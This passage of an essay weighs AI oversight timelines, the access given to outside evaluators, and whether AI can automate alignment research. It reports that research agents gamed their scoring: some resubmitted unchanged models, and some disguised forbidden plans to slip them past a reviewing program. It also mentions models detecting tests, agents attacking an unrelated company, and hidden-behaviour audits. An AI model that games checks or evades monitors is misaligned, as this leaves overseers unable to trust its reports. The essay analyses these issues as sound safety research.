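| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months | Only pre-approved staff may speak freely to the team |
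| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run so far |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The gap between promise and practice is much wider at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees are unlikely to come forward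 with anything embarrassing.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to give assessors more access over time.

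At Anthropic, METR's access is much closer to what the company promised. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. But Anthropic decides what counts as a justified redaction, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. ETV Bharat reports that this study was separate from the embedded programme.

Independence is a problem at both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties. Anthropic also offered a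 job to one co-author of METR's November report during the project. Mother Jones reports that the co-author declined and that METR would now require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A senior American bank examiner can't take a job at a bank they examined for a year after leaving the regulator. Banks can't choose their examiners or refuse to open their books. Examiners keep what they see confidential, so a bank can't cite trade secrets to withhold records. Evaluators at AI companies have none of this legal protection. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended an arrangement, the evaluators could complain publicly but couldn't force the company to keep them.

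### What could be ready in two, five and ten years

If past durations hold, the dates look like this.

| By the end of | What could be working | How the estimate comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | State disclosure laws, the first Illinois audits, the first large EU fine over a general-purpose model, and evaluators on terms that companies set | The laws have already passed. The first large GDPR fine came 8 months after the rules applied, which would mean April 2027 |
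| 2031 | A federal agency that audits models and can stop a company from using them | January 2029 at the Federal Aviation Agency's pace, counted from the Hugging Face attack. October 2031 at the AI Act's pace, counted from the June 2026 draft |
| 2036 | Possibly an international treaty with inspections | January 2034 if the attack has the same effect as the ozone hole. August 2041 at the Montreal Protocol's full pace, counted from the calls for a pause in 2023 |

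The federal agency could also come later than 2031. At the GDPR's pace, it would not fine anyone until June 2033. The treaty is the most doubtful item, since it would take until 2049 at the pace of nuclear safeguards.

In June, Amodei expected powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If it arrives then, governments will have disclosure rules, some regulatory powers in Europe and perhaps the first few audits. A decade would probably be enough to build a working national regulator, but governments would have to move unusually fast to conclude a treaty in that time.

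But these stages can overlap. The EU took 38 months to adopt the AI Act and another 26 to gain its powers over general-purpose models. An American regulator that hired and trained staff while Congress debated could start work soon after the law passed, just as SB 53 took effect within three months.

### How to tell whether the process is getting faster

Illinois offers the clearest test. Its audits can begin on time if it has published an audit standard and approved enough auditors by the end of 2027. Otherwise it will probably have to postpone them, as the EU did with its high-risk duties. In the EU, a sign of progress would be the Commission's own staff or contractors testing a leading model before August 2027, when its first year with the power to do so ends. In the US federal government, a budget for examiners would be a stronger sign than another bill, because a regulator without examiners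 has to rely on what companies report.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect releases. If OpenAI also lets assessors read internal messages and speak to any employee in confidence, it will have fulfilled its promise in months instead of years.

Outside evaluators need speed as well as access. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator who takes two to three months will usually be describing a model the company has replaced. Outside oversight would be keeping up with development for the first time if reviews appeared before the next model and a company changed its plans in response to one of them.

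## What must be built beforehand and what can wait?

If the United States moved at the pace of the EU's AI Act, it would have a working AI regulator in late 2031, and Amodei didn't expect a full scan for hidden faults before 2030. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, it will come before both. How bad that would be depends on which tools and rules must exist by then to be of much use, and which can be built later, perhaps with AI's help.

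### Why some work can't wait for a warning

Work can wait for a clear warning only if there will still be time to finish it before powerful AI arrives. Amodei considers Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, proof that AI models now matter for national security. In June he expected powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If he is right on both counts, the warning came about 15 to 27 months before powerful AI. The US Federal Aviation Agency, one of the fastest comparable regulators, was working 30 months after the accident that prompted it, and the AI Act took 64 months. A government that began work on the day of the warning would be 3 to 15 months late at the aviation agency's pace and three to four years late at the AI Act's.

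Better technology doesn't necessarily make governments faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the history of the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. AI could speed up research in this way, but people would still need time to learn, argue and hold elections.

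Some harms are also permanent. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but nobody can undo the theft of a model or the spread of a virus. A political takeover may be permanent too. If a small group used moderately capable AI to take over a government, people couldn't use a later, better AI to restore democracy, because the same group would control it.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

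### Why acting early can waste effort

People regulate technologies badly when they don't yet understand them. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and by the time they are obvious, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. Amodei mentions the dilemma when he explains why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure rules. The first draft of the EU's AI Act is another example, since it left out general-purpose models.

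In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence either. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested.

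Researchers have a similar problem, because they may learn little about later models from studying early ones. This is why Amodei compared studying the models of 2023 to experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about experiments on deception. But some ideas from weak models have lasted, and the circuit tracing of 2025 builds on work done on early image-recognition models.

AI may also soon do some of the work much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people searching for new drugs by hand shortly before AI transforms drug discovery. If AI made a field of research ten times as fast from 2029, two years of work today would save less than three months then. The early work would still be worthwhile if somebody needed the result before 2029, or if it helped AI start doing the research sooner. More generally, a post for the Global Priorities Project recommends concentrating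 early on choosing a direction, improving skills and expanding the field.

### What to leave to advanced AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a test for which problems people can defer. They are replying to the view that only alignment needs attention now, because an aligned superintelligence would solve everything else and a misaligned one would make everything else irrelevant. They accept this for some problems, but not if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

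1. Will the problem arise before there is AI that can help to solve it?
2. Will a chance to solve it disappear before then? Early decisions may set precedents, the work may be slow in ways that AI can't change, or the parties may stop wanting a deal once they know who holds power.

Even when both answers are no, early work can be worthwhile if it makes AI's help available sooner or gets decision-makers to use that help. Nanotechnology is one of the problems MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly defer, because they expect it to come late.

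The test often gives different answers for different parts of the same project.

| Project | Start now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Model-inspection tool | A check good enough for the first AI researchers | A complete explanation of how a model works |
| Audit law | Inspectors, their right of access and the power to stop a model | The exact tests and thresholds |
| Chip-level verification | Monitoring devices in new chips and data centres | The limits that countries set on training |
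| Legal status of AI systems | Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm | Whether AI systems have rights |

Companies already use AI to develop its successors. They therefore need to know whether these AI systems are trustworthy before letting them build the inspection tool, so people have to build at least the first version. That version only has to work on models somewhat better than today's.

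An audit law is urgent because committees, elections and vetoes will still slow Congress down, however good its AI advisers are. But the law can let an agency set the tests and change them later, which avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, though he wouldn't write them yet. A government that already had inspectors could introduce those rules much faster.

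Every year of delay makes monitoring AI chips a bigger job. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year. If every new chip had a monitoring device from today, the devices would cover 60% of that computing power after one year and 84% after two, assuming that old chips stay in use. If governments began two years later, they would start with about six times as much unmonitored computing power. AI might design a better device, but technicians would still have to install it in thousands of data centres. The United States and China may also find it harder to agree once they know which of them is ahead.

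AI rights are the best candidate for deferral. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, and mistakes in either direction could be terrible. Companies might create vast numbers of AIs that suffer, but if every copy of an AI had a vote, the AIs that copied themselves fastest would gain the most political power. Having rights could make AIs less inclined to deceive people, or it could help them take over.

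MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on AI consciousness and rights to begin early, because AI's owners have a financial interest in the answer. Companies might train models to deny being conscious, whether or not it's true. Governments could postpone any permanent decision about rights but ban such training in the meantime, because that training would destroy some of the evidence they need. Liability rules can't wait, because AI agents have already attacked a company unrelated to their task.

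### Ten alignment failures in 48 hours each

How much people can safely leave to AI depends on how soon it can do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had outperformed people on one open problem. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test, in which agents worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (here meaning giving in to a user's false belief).

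For each fault, four agents surveyed existing research. Five others, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the other four. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

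The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method that neglected one benchmark scored poorly. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, and one that closes none of it on the third scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

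For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. A weaker model can therefore do much of the work of fixing known faults in a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

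### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. One researcher earned $1,200 for eight hours.

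The comparison is less fair than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had at most eight hours per idea and never saw a result, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, or 8 points if the standard deviation was 3. That can't explain a difference of 65 points, but the agents' chance to learn from 150 results might. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and people who had seen those results would have tried something else.

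Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, all the agents had read the same human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. In a single run without the survey of existing research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. People also built the benchmarks. The agents were very good at applying and refining existing ideas, but their results don't show that they could find an idea that was missing.

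Speed also depended on short experiments. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need about three months to make 150 attempts.

### Can people trust AI's safety research?

We should rely on AI's help with safety only as far as we have reason to trust it. Chen and colleagues found that AI agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to get a forbidden plan past the program that reviewed it by disguising the plan. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked for cheating, so the true number is higher if it missed any.

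AI could mislead people even without trying to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that judging whether a new model is safe involves questions that people often get wrong, such as how far a result from a weak model applies to a strong one. If people train AIs to do alignment research using human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Later experiments would reveal such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after a company had released a dangerous model.

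Bowkis and colleagues also worry that many AI-written studies could share the same mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each half as likely for such a model as for a sound one. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make their results reassuring whether or not the model was sound, the risk is about 1 in 40. Another hundred studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

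Existing checks offer limited reassurance. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment as severe as it found.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful because people can check some kinds of research much better than others. The easiest to check is research aimed at improving a number, like the agents' work in August. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments can test its claims. Conceptual research is the hardest, since people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith wants AI to do a huge amount of experimental work first, including on how to catch AIs that deceive people or hold back their best work. People could then use the results to decide when to trust AI's conceptual research. His plan can start before AI can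 be trusted with conceptual research, but it requires enough time between the first useful AI researchers and much more dangerous systems. Carlsmith considers a shortage of time an extremely serious problem and has no clever solution to it.

### Whether some research needs 10 to 30 years

Some people doubt that AI can speed up the conceptual work at all. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* builds on alignment researcher Nate Soares's argument that some problems require one person to think deeply for many years, so adding more people doesn't help. The essay's author fears that aligning superintelligence could take 10 to 30 years of such work. People would have to define ideas that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, and do so precisely enough that a far more intelligent system couldn't exploit a gap. The author thinks Anthropic should stop racing if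 there is even a 15% chance that a pause that long is needed.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that 15% would be high enough to matter, but put the chance at 5%, and later at 2 to 5%. He thought it could be much more likely that alignment takes at least some years of sequential research with stronger models. His colleague Drake Thomas questioned whether anyone has to align an unlimited superintelligence in one step. If an AI with an IQ equivalent of 150 can help align one of 155, and that one can help with 160, people might reach a system that can stop others from building reckless AI, and then take their time over the rest. The Sonnet experiment is a small example of such a step. The essay's author finds this reasonable but fears that a system that capable would already be close to dangerous, and that working with AI tempts researchers to replace hard problems with easier ones.

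Another reply is that AI can speed up each researcher as well as add more of them. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Suppose a problem takes 20 years of work that must be done in sequence, with 18 years spent thinking and 2 spent waiting for experiments. At 50 times human speed, the thinking would take about four months and the whole project about 2.4 years. If 10 of the 20 years were spent waiting, the project would still take more than 10 years. People also have to follow the argument before they can rely on it. If an argument had 40 steps and each took a month to check, checking it would take over three years.

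All the percentages in this dispute are guesses, and we can't settle it by looking at history. Physicists had strong experimental evidence against the aether, a supposed medium for light, in 1887, but Einstein didn't publish special relativity until 1905. We can't tell how many of those 18 years a thousand more physicists, or much faster ones, would have saved.

### What would show that months can replace a decade

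To do ten years of work in six months, AI would have to make the whole research process 20 times as fast. The August experiment can't show whether it could, because nobody had more than eight hours to develop an idea. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ends. The agents could start with each project's early notes and code. Judges who knew the outcome would record how long the agents took to reach it and how often the agents confidently reached a wrong conclusion instead.

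Researchers would need to repeat this with projects of different lengths. If agents completed one-month, six-month and two-year projects about 20 times as fast as people, long chains of reasoning would not seem to be an obstacle. If the speed-up fell from 20-fold to 10-fold and then to 3-fold as projects got longer, a decade of work would probably take more than three years. Long projects are difficult to test fairly because people publish parts of them along the way, and the agents may have read those parts.

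A new safety tool would be more convincing than a repeated discovery. In AuditBench, an AI investigator found the hidden behavior of the hardest models only 22% of the time. Suppose agents worked on inspection tools for six months, and auditors using them then found 90% of hidden faults in equally difficult models, with few false alarms. This would be strong evidence that AI can compress years of interpretability research, provided that independent teams had built the models and the faults were of kinds the agents had never encountered. If the success rate rose only for faults the agents had practised on, they would just have repeated what they did in August.
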